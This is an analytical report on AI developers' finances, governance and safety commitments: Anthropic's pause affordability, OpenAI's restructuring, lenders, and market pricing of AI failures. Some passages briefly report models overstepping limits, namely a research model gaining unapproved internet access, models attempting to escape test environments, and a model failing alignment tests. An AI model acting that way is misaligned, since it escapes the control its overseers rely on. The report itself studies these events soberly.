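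The SpaceXAI estimate also assumes that Anthropic's payment schedule includes $3.1 billion a month until May 2029. If Anthropic counted only the months before it can leave, cancelling would save much less.

### Promised money from business partners

The estimates leave out money that Google and Amazon have promised conditionally. According to Zinner's account of the filing, Google still has up to $20 billion to provide and Amazon up to $15 billion, which is less than the totals in press reports from April. Together, these amounts would extend the pause by about six months.

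A safety delay would affect the two investors' funding differently. Amazon's money becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which it could do without releasing a model. Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous 12 months. Because these targets cover a whole year, a short delay might do little harm. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level for a year, the 12-month total would reach almost $68 billion. A pause would therefore cause Anthropic to miss a target only if the target rose very steeply or customers left quickly.

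Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. If it used the option, the money it had promised for later would shrink by up to $10 billion. Some of the cash raised in November may therefore have replaced funding Anthropic already expected. If so, adding both that cash and the full amount Google had promised to Anthropic's buffer would count some of the money twice.

### Who votes at Anthropic

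Measured by votes, outside investors have little control over Anthropic. The company has several classes of share, whose rights Anthropic describes on the first page of its registration statement:

| Share class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
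| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Holders of class A shares have at most 49.9% of the general votes. Some of them are probably founders and employees, so outside investors hold an even smaller percentage. Outside investors control no board seats, because the trust chooses a majority of the directors and the founders can outvote everyone else in electing the rest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did not change these terms.

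Outsiders cannot gain a majority by buying more shares. A business partner's class N shares generally turn into class A shares when it sells them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer then gets votes, but only from the remaining 49.9%. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. He says the trust looks well suited to ordinary governance but not to AI safety. Whether anyone could make the trustees do their job in a dispute is a separate legal question.

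Founders and employees also have money at stake. Class E and class F shares carry votes but no claim on profits, so their holders can, in principle, vote for a costly delay without reducing the value of those shares. But many of them also own ordinary shares, and after the listing they can see every day what a delay might cost them.

Contracts probably put more financial pressure on Anthropic than shareholders' votes do. Kahn reports that the company told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

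### OpenAI

OpenAI depends more on new money. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

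Anthropic had an adjusted profit margin of 15% in the same quarter. The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This could make OpenAI's revenue look smaller, but it cannot explain a loss of that size.

OpenAI's commitments are difficult to establish. In November 2025, *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) put them at $1.4 trillion for energy and computing. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI gave investors a computing figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. The two later figures seem to be planned spending, which a developer can abandon much more easily than signed contracts, so comparing them with Anthropic's $900.9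 billion would be a mistake.

OpenAI also expects its operations and investments to use $278 billion more cash than they bring in between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. That averages $4.6 billion a month. Outsiders cannot calculate OpenAI's obligations-to-cash ratio or its affordable pause because the company does not publish its cash balance. At the third-quarter rate of loss, about $3.6 billion a month, each $10 billion in cash would last less than three months. A pause in developing new models might save some research costs and make the money last longer.

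Investors have been willing to cover the losses so far. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the investment group SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia, which supply computing power and chips, accounted for almost three-quarters of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, had completed the first $11 billion and had postponed any stock market listing until 2027.

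OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the board when the company restructured in 2025, so OpenAI could also have a low score for outside control. But if a company needs regular funding, investors can still influence a release by waiting to see whether it happens before they invest. Anthropic could probably ignore this pressure for a year or two, while OpenAI may be able to ignore it only until its cash runs out.

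### SpaceXAI and its parent company

The ratios work poorly for a developer inside a larger group, such as SpaceXAI. Its parent, SpaceX, also finances rockets and satellites. If SpaceX borrowed to build a rocket factory, the group's debt would rise even though the AI business owed nothing more. SpaceX could also use satellite profits to support the AI business through a long delay. Calculating how long a pause such a developer could afford requires knowing how much its parent would be willing to spend on it, which is a management decision that doesn't appear in the accounts.

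SpaceXAI is unusual because it also collects rent from a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres. Later agreements raised the total to $3.1 billion a month. This income may make it easier for SpaceXAI to delay its own models, but SpaceXAI could lose it at 90 days' notice. If Anthropic paused development and cancelled the agreements, its finances would improve and SpaceXAI's would get worse.

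### Where the lenders stand

Other companies do most of the borrowing that supports AI developers. A developer promises to rent computing power for years, and the supplier uses that promise to borrow money for chips and buildings. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) calls such contracts "quasi-credit" because they support debt even though the developer itself has borrowed nothing.

Edwards cites a Financial Times estimate that put the debt of OpenAI's partners at $96 billion by November 2025, including $38 billion of loans still under discussion. The partners had borrowed the other $58 billion or so, with $30 billion going to SoftBank, Oracle and the computing company CoreWeave, and $28 billion to the investment firm Blue Owl and the data-centre builder Crusoe. The estimate is a year old, and some of these companies would have borrowed for other customers too.

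Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* describes a June 2026 deal that financed chips for Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company, which borrowed $35 billion, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and if it stops paying, the company can sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover some of any shortfall, and Cape Fear Advisors puts the guaranteed part of the debt at $29 billion. The debt does not appear in Anthropic's accounts, although Anthropic's payments support it.

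Broadcom's guarantee may be weakest when lenders most need it, because if several AI developers stopped paying at once, many used chips would go on sale and Broadcom's sales of new ones would probably fall. Lenders with a guarantee depend on Broadcom's finances, while those without one depend on the resale value of the chips, which newer designs can overtake within two or three years.

Hepp's estimates suggest how much other lending supports AI computing, and what might worry each group of lenders:

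| Type of lending | Estimated amount | What would make lenders react |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the largest cloud companies | $520 billion | Doubts about the company's overall credit |
| Loans for data centres and similar projects | $250 billion | A tenant in financial trouble, a broken covenant or a loan that needs replacing |
| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | A fall in the value of the chips |

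None of these lenders has an obvious reason to monitor safety testing. They may even prefer a cautious developer to one that risks a ruinous accident, and would worry about a delay only if it lasted long enough to threaten the rent payments.

A supplier's lenders would probably pressure the supplier first, because it owes them the money. A data-centre owner whose tenant looked weak might break a covenant or struggle to replace an expiring loan. Anthropic has warned investors that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build facilities, and could deliver late or not at all if that financing became scarce. A safety delay could therefore reduce a developer's future computing power even if the developer never missed a payment.

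Bond markets already distinguish between suppliers. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of debt against default cost about $104,000 a year for Oracle and $640,000 for CoreWeave, according to Edwards. CoreWeave had about $14 billion of debt and expected only $5 billion in revenue that year. These prices reflect how likely each supplier is to repay, which depends partly on its customers, but they contain almost no information about how those customers test their models.

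Shareholders would also absorb most of the losses from a collapse in AI investment. In Hepp's severe scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or roughly 1% as much. According to economic theory, companies are most tempted to gamble when lenders would bear much of the loss, and across the AI industry lenders would bear very little. The temptation could be much greater at an individual supplier with heavy debts and only one or two large customers.

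## What happened to safety commitments as developers raised money

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, to keep itself able to afford a pause (Anthropic, 2023). No other AI developer seems to have come closer to voluntarily adopting a leverage limit. By late 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to last about two to three years without a new model.

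### Anthropic's promise to afford a pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the precautions in place. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. The affordable pause is based on the same idea. Business partners would keep their access to existing models during a pause or delay.

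Anthropic never stated how long a pause it could support. A lender would have wanted a figure, such as enough cash for twelve months without a new model. Anthropic also published no accounts at the time, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

Anthropic left the financial promise out of the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The company still committed to pause training if a model needed security that wasn't ready, but to prepare for such a pause, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". The policy's list of changes includes details as small as the safety margin used in testing but doesn't mention finances. The third version, from February 2026, doesn't restore the promise, and neither do any of the changes Anthropic has listed since.

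Anthropic probably could have kept the promise and still signed its long computing contracts, most of which it signed after dropping the promise. That holds at least until its bills rise in late 2027, since two years is a long pause by industry standards. Dropping the promise matters more after that, because Anthropic no longer has a public reason to hold back cash as its obligations grow.

The second version also made it easier for Anthropic to relax its precautions. In 2023 it had allowed itself to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so in a much more likely situation, when another developer was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent precautions. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by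 Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, concludes that this exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its security standard and no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The last big funding round had closed ten weeks before the May change, so the approaching release is a more likely reason for the timing than the money.

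The main changes line up with Anthropic's funding as follows. The valuations before 2025 come from press reports:

| Date | What Anthropic did | Nearest large funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised to pause if necessary and to be able to afford it | $450 million in May, and up to $4 billion from Amazon six days after the promise | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Kept the pause, dropped the financial promise and widened the exception | The rest of Amazon's $4 billion in March, and another $4 billion in November | About $18 billion |
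| March and May 2025 | Dropped the promise on future tests and narrowed the security standard | $3.5 billion in March | $61.5 billion |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did | $30 billion, 12 days earlier | $380 billion |
| November 2026 | Paused the general release of new advanced models | A listing that raised $81.3 billion, 11 days earlier | $1.5 trillion |

Every row of the table except the last fits the theory that outside capital weakens safety commitments. Anthropic's valuation rose more than ninetyfold between the first and third versions of the policy, while its promises became weaker. But its revenue, staff, model capabilities and number of serious competitors also grew over that period, and comparing the promises with any of these would show the same pattern.

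The 12-day gap between the $30 billion round and the third version is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic announced four large investments in the year before that version, so a random day in that year had about a 15% chance of falling within two weeks after one of them (4 × 14 ÷ 365). A company that raises money this often will make many decisions shortly after a round.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

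Anthropic gave its reason in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

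Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In both situations, Anthropic would lose little ground to a careless rival by delaying. In terms of the decision rule set out earlier, Anthropic now promises to wait mainly when C, the profit lost by waiting, is low.

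Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety targets that it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target and six weeks before the listing. Meeting that goal took effort but did not require Anthropic to hold back a product, so financial pressure was unlikely to interfere.

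Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has defended it on other grounds. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinously expensive pause, which gave staff a reason to conclude that it hadn't. A borrower close to breaching a covenant has a similar reason to make its accounts look better than they are. Karnofsky also thinks that some of the old requirements could not be met, especially protecting models from theft by the most capable governments, and that it was better to change course openly than to wait until the last moment.

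Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse, since 11 more companies have adopted similar frameworks. They suggest that Anthropic could easily have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. That would have revived part of the financial promise it dropped in 2024, with a number outsiders could check.

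Other critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had let people interpret the old one. Many had believed that the company would bind itself, and some say they made career decisions on that basis. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that abandoning an unworkable promise was right, but that those who break promises should still answer for it. If nobody does, a developer loses less by breaking its next promise, and that loss is B in the decision rule.

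A shortage of cash cannot explain the decision, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. Investor pressure could explain it, but no published funding term seems to have required the change, and Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year. Gan's model of racing labs also gives the stated reason some support, because in it a lab that slows down alone gets only part of the safety benefit. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. By 2026 the conditions for a pause were much closer to being met, so the promise had become harder to keep.

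### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise of computing power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could accept investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new company that July.

The cap on investors' returns could have made delays easier, although it did not commit the developer to any. An investor who has reached the limit gains nothing from faster growth. But the limit was 100 times the original investment, so investors would reach it only after extraordinary success, and until then they would want speed as much as any other investor.

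In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Ten months later, both leaders of the team doing this research had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune at the time that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

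OpenAI had a shortage of chips, which ChatGPT also needed, when it failed to keep this promise. It was not short of investment, since Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to put in billions more. The promise became easier to keep as OpenAI added computing power, because it covered only 20% of the July 2023 amount. After a fivefold increase, that would have been 4% of the total. OpenAI still fell short, which suggests that its leaders had other priorities, perhaps because outside capital had helped them build a product that could use every available chip.

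OpenAI's non-profit board had formal control of the company, but its decision to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 did not last. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board had not given a broken safety commitment as its reason. But a measure of outside control based on votes would have given investors a score of zero that week, even though they helped to overturn the board's decision.

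### Investors who asked for a restructuring

OpenAI's next two funding rounds are the most direct evidence that investors can change a developer's rules. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, investors could ask for their money back, or treat it as a loan, if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company and remove its profit cap within two years.

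In March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure would therefore have cost OpenAI as much as $20 billion from this round alone.

These terms worked like covenants in reverse, pushing OpenAI to remove a limit on investors' gains. A redemption right put similar pressure on ODN, an American company that sold businesses to build up cash for its investors.

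OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control as well, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline, and this removed the cap. The non-profit received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose, and kept the power to appoint the corporation's board.

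The attorneys general also obtained conditions on safety. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A safety committee can stop the release of a model. The first condition amounts to setting w, the weight given to investors in the decision rule, at zero for safety and security decisions. It is unclear whether directors can ignore investors while the company depends on them for new money.

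Investors got the end of the profit cap, as they had demanded, while two state officials protected the non-profit's control. This is good evidence that outside capital can cause a change, because the demand and its deadline were part of the deal. It is weaker evidence about safety commitments, because the cap only affected who received the profits.

In April 2025, two weeks after announcing the SoftBank round, OpenAI updated its framework for dangerous capabilities so that it could adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Anthropic had adopted a very similar exception six months earlier under quite different funding terms, so competition is a simpler explanation than funding.

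### Developers that held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies slowed down while raising more money than ever. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

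OpenAI delayed releasing Astra even though it needed investors to cover its losses, and it was still able to raise money in November. A theory based on financial need would have predicted that the company would release Astra and explain the test results away.

The delays were short, however. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose about $1.3 billion in eleven days, most of which it would have lost anyway. It may also have acted partly out of self-interest, because a model that escapes its test environment can damage its developer. These pauses show that a company dependent on outside capital can accept a small cost, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a year's delay.

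Altman has also said that a stock market listing would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI. Staying private would spare the company the pressure of quarterly forecasts. But a company may have purely financial reasons for avoiding a listing, and staying private does not reduce OpenAI's need for money.

Anthropic also put resources into safety. According to Fortune (2026), it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026. It also built a system that automatically stops a model that seems to be trying to escape its test environment. In the same month, Google and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $65 billion, and Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. These steps did not directly delay a product, but they left fewer engineers to build features that customers would pay for.

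In September, two months before the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called for developers to slow frontier AI development. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would probably have waited until after the sale. But a developer gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, and Mowshowitz got the impression from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

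McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expected the listing to test Anthropic's promises. On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The shares rose on the news.

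No clear written promise seems to have forced Anthropic to do this. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, dated July 2026, committed the company only to "strongly consider pausing" outside the situations it listed. Anthropic had added those words in April and called them mostly a clarification. The promise was strong in 2024 and weak by late 2026, so someone predicting Anthropic's behaviour from the policy's text would have expected a pause in 2024, not late 2026. Changes in written commitments are the easiest thing to count, but they may therefore be a poor guide to what a developer will do.

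The pause also seems inconsistent with the reason Anthropic had given in February, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The two may be consistent because Anthropic paused only general release. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still train stronger ones or use them in its own research, so it need not fall behind. That would make the pause less of a sacrifice than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which also covered training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also sets out principles for legislation that would bind every developer.

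Outside capital may have made the pause easier, since Anthropic had just raised tens of billions of dollars. But former allies were also criticizing the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents the announcement in the context of this mounting criticism. If Anthropic feared losing more researchers, it had a selfish reason to be seen to act.

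### Developers with other kinds of funding

Google DeepMind does not have to raise money from outside investors because its parent company, Alphabet, funds it. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, when Alphabet had about $96 billion in cash and short-term investments and very little debt. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Alphabet would have scored as very safe on every ratio proposed so far. A ban on weapons work differs from a promise to delay a model, but it also meant giving up revenue to limit harm.

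xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline and published the framework in August, after raising $10 billion in July, half of it debt. A lack of interest explains the delay better than a lack of money, because finishing a document costs almost nothing compared with delaying a model. Elon Musk, the founder, was firmly in control, so no outside investor could have forced him to miss the deadline.

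Safe Superintelligence is almost the opposite of a developer with large bills and demanding customers. Ilya Sutskever, who with Leike had led OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, co-founded the company in 2024. It has raised about $3 billion, at a valuation that reached $32 billion in April 2025, without selling a product. Its founders said this would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. With no revenue to lose, a delay costs the company only its running expenses. But its investors have paid for a future product, and the company has not yet had to choose between keeping a promise and selling something that customers want.

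### Explanations other than money

Four explanations fit at least part of this record:

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Outside capital | OpenAI's removal of the profit cap | Google's weapons promise, Anthropic's pause after its listing |
| Competition | Anthropic's third policy, OpenAI's 2025 exception, Google's stated reason | OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra |
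| Government pressure | Perhaps Google's weapons promise | Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands |
| Changed beliefs | Karnofsky's case for the third policy, the pauses of 2026 | xAI's missed deadline |

Competition accounts for the most cases, and it is also the reason companies prefer to give. They would probably give it even if investors were the true cause, since blaming rivals sounds better than blaming shareholders who wanted revenue. Competition and investor pressure are also hard to separate, because investors fund several developers at once, and each developer spends the money on chips that put pressure on the others. Even a company with patient investors could face a higher C because a rival's investors were impatient.

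The timing of events makes government pressure easier to test as an explanation. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the third version of the policy to threats from the US Department of Defense. The week Anthropic published that version, the department was demanding that the company allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. If Anthropic had changed its policy to please the department, it would hardly have refused this demand. The refusal also shows a developer keeping an expensive promise two weeks after a huge funding round.

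Changed beliefs are the hardest explanation to rule out. Karnofsky's arguments may have persuaded people, and the alarming behaviour of models in 2026 may have persuaded others to slow down. But money can influence beliefs, and some critics of the third policy pointed out that its defenders stood to gain from Anthropic's success. Capital also pays for growth, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Former staff told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. In the decision rule, a weaker safety culture would lower V, the value that the people in charge place on keeping a commitment, even if no investor asked for anything.

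There are far too few developers to settle by counting whether raising money weakens safety commitments. Of the five discussed here, all but Safe Superintelligence have weakened, dropped or missed a commitment, and all but Google DeepMind raised money directly from outside investors. If the one developer without its own investors had also been the one with a clean record, the pattern would have seemed to support the theory perfectly, but it would have had a one-in-five chance of arising by luck. The actual record doesn't show that pattern, because Google dropped a promise without needing outside money.

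Evidence about how a decision came about is more useful than another count. For example, the conditions in OpenAI's funding rounds show what investors wanted, by when, and how much money depended on it. Dated policy drafts, or board minutes from the weeks around a funding round, would also help.

A missed revenue target could be the best test of a developer's safety commitments. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to check whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after Anthropic missed such a target. Comparing developers that just missed a target with others that just met it could isolate the effect of the funding terms, much as Chatterjee and colleagues did for broken loan covenants. But they had more than 2,000 companies and could see the limits in the contracts, whereas Anthropic has redacted its targets.

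## Whether markets, insurers and courts put a price on safety failures

A bank's accounts show bad lending quickly. Suppose a bank has lent 100 and owes 92, which leaves equity of 8. If it then expects to lose 3 on those loans, accounting rules require it to write them down to 97. Equity falls to 5 and the debt-to-equity ratio rises from 11.5 to 18.4, often before any borrower has missed a payment. The bank's managers, shareholders and regulator can see the change and act on it.

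A developer that releases a model after too little testing normally records only the revenue in its accounts. If the model nearly helps someone build a weapon, no asset loses value and the developer owes nothing. Caution, however, appears in the accounts as a cost. If OpenAI had kept training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, its results for the quarter would probably have looked slightly better.

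Companies must record a liability once they will probably have to pay for some harm and can estimate the amount. A safety failure can therefore appear in a developer's accounts, but only if someone makes the developer pay for it.

### Which failures companies report

The American property company Zillow lost about $304 million after its pricing algorithm led it to pay too much for houses. Zillow owned the houses, so it had to write them down much as a bank writes down a loan. It also told investors, which is unusual after an AI failure. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from a public database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the companies' filings for the following year. They found that the companies identified only four of the incidents in those filings and reported a related legal consequence for three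 more.

Those seven cases mostly involved a large loss or a formal legal process. General Motors, for instance, reported costs of about $478 million at its driverless-car business, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla did not find that companies reported the most harmful incidents more often, though seven cases are too few to rule that out.

Most companies instead warn about AI in general terms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had at least mentioned the type of risk involved in an incident, by comparing 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

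Alphabet's filings have warned of some harms from its products but not others. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings had warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. The filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards. An angry user can sue or leave, but readers who lose a newspaper have no obvious claim against a search engine.

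Companies have become more open. The share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% in the period since 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues saw what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost. US law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so an incident might cost Alphabet millions without requiring disclosure.

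### What share prices respond to

Investors might punish a company for a failure that never appears in its accounts. To check, economists estimate how the company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market and subtract that from how they actually moved. They call the result an abnormal return.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. The study covered only five American banks and financial companies, so one or two bad cases could account for much of the average. The result also may not apply to AI developers, because these companies used AI rather than developing it, and banks depend unusually heavily on their customers' trust.

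The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provides better evidence that investors care about AI risks. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over the two weeks after the release, shares in low-scoring companies returned 4 percentage points less than those in high-scoring companies. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and the scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for the low-scoring companies, so investors probably wanted a higher return for holding shares that might suddenly lose value.

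The same pattern appeared a year later when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The dismissal raised doubts about AI safety but revealed nothing new about what AI could do. This challenges the view that markets ignore AI risks. However, Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to study the users of AI. They also measured fear of data breaches and lawsuits, which cost the company itself money.

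Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether investors price four types of AI risk. The method measures how strongly each company's shares move with unexpected changes in news coverage, and whether investors earn more for holding the most sensitive ones. Only one risk, labelled misinformation, had a reliable price. Shares that were highly sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive shares. But its peaks came from news about AI laws and policy, so investors seem to have been pricing uncertainty about regulation.

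Shen could not get a testable measure from coverage of AI system failures. Financial theory still gives a reason to expect a low price for such failures. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies hardly notices an accident at one of them, so they don't demand extra return for the risk.

Share prices also moved after Dario Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the calls, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and Advanced Micro Devices 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%.

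Investors who suddenly feared a catastrophe would have had little reason to buy Alphabet, which develops some of the most advanced models itself. The split makes more sense if they expected less spending on data centres, because chipmakers would lose sales while the companies that buy the chips could save money and keep earning from what they had already built. On this reading, share prices reflected lost growth and hardly reflected the risk of a catastrophe.

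One day's prices can support other readings, though. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates again. The analyst Gil Luria doubted that developers were slowing down. The calls may also have had opposite effects, because they warned of greater danger while making it more likely that someone would reduce it. Investors do not always punish caution, since Anthropic's shares rose in November when it paused the general release of new advanced models.

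A rival's success can lower a developer's market price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examined trading around the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Futures that let traders bet on the value of private companies fell by 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI. The study presents the link between the release and these falls as an interpretation, not proof. Still, a chief executive who watched these prices would learn more about how falling behind affects a developer's value than about how an unsafe release would affect it.

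### What insurers will cover

An insurer could act much like a cautious lender. If it expects to pay for accidents, it charges more when the risk is higher, and it may require precautions before offering coverage. *AI Governance through Markets* gives the example of commercial property owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. If a developer's premium doubled whenever it skipped a round of tests, it would pay for skipping them before anyone was harmed.

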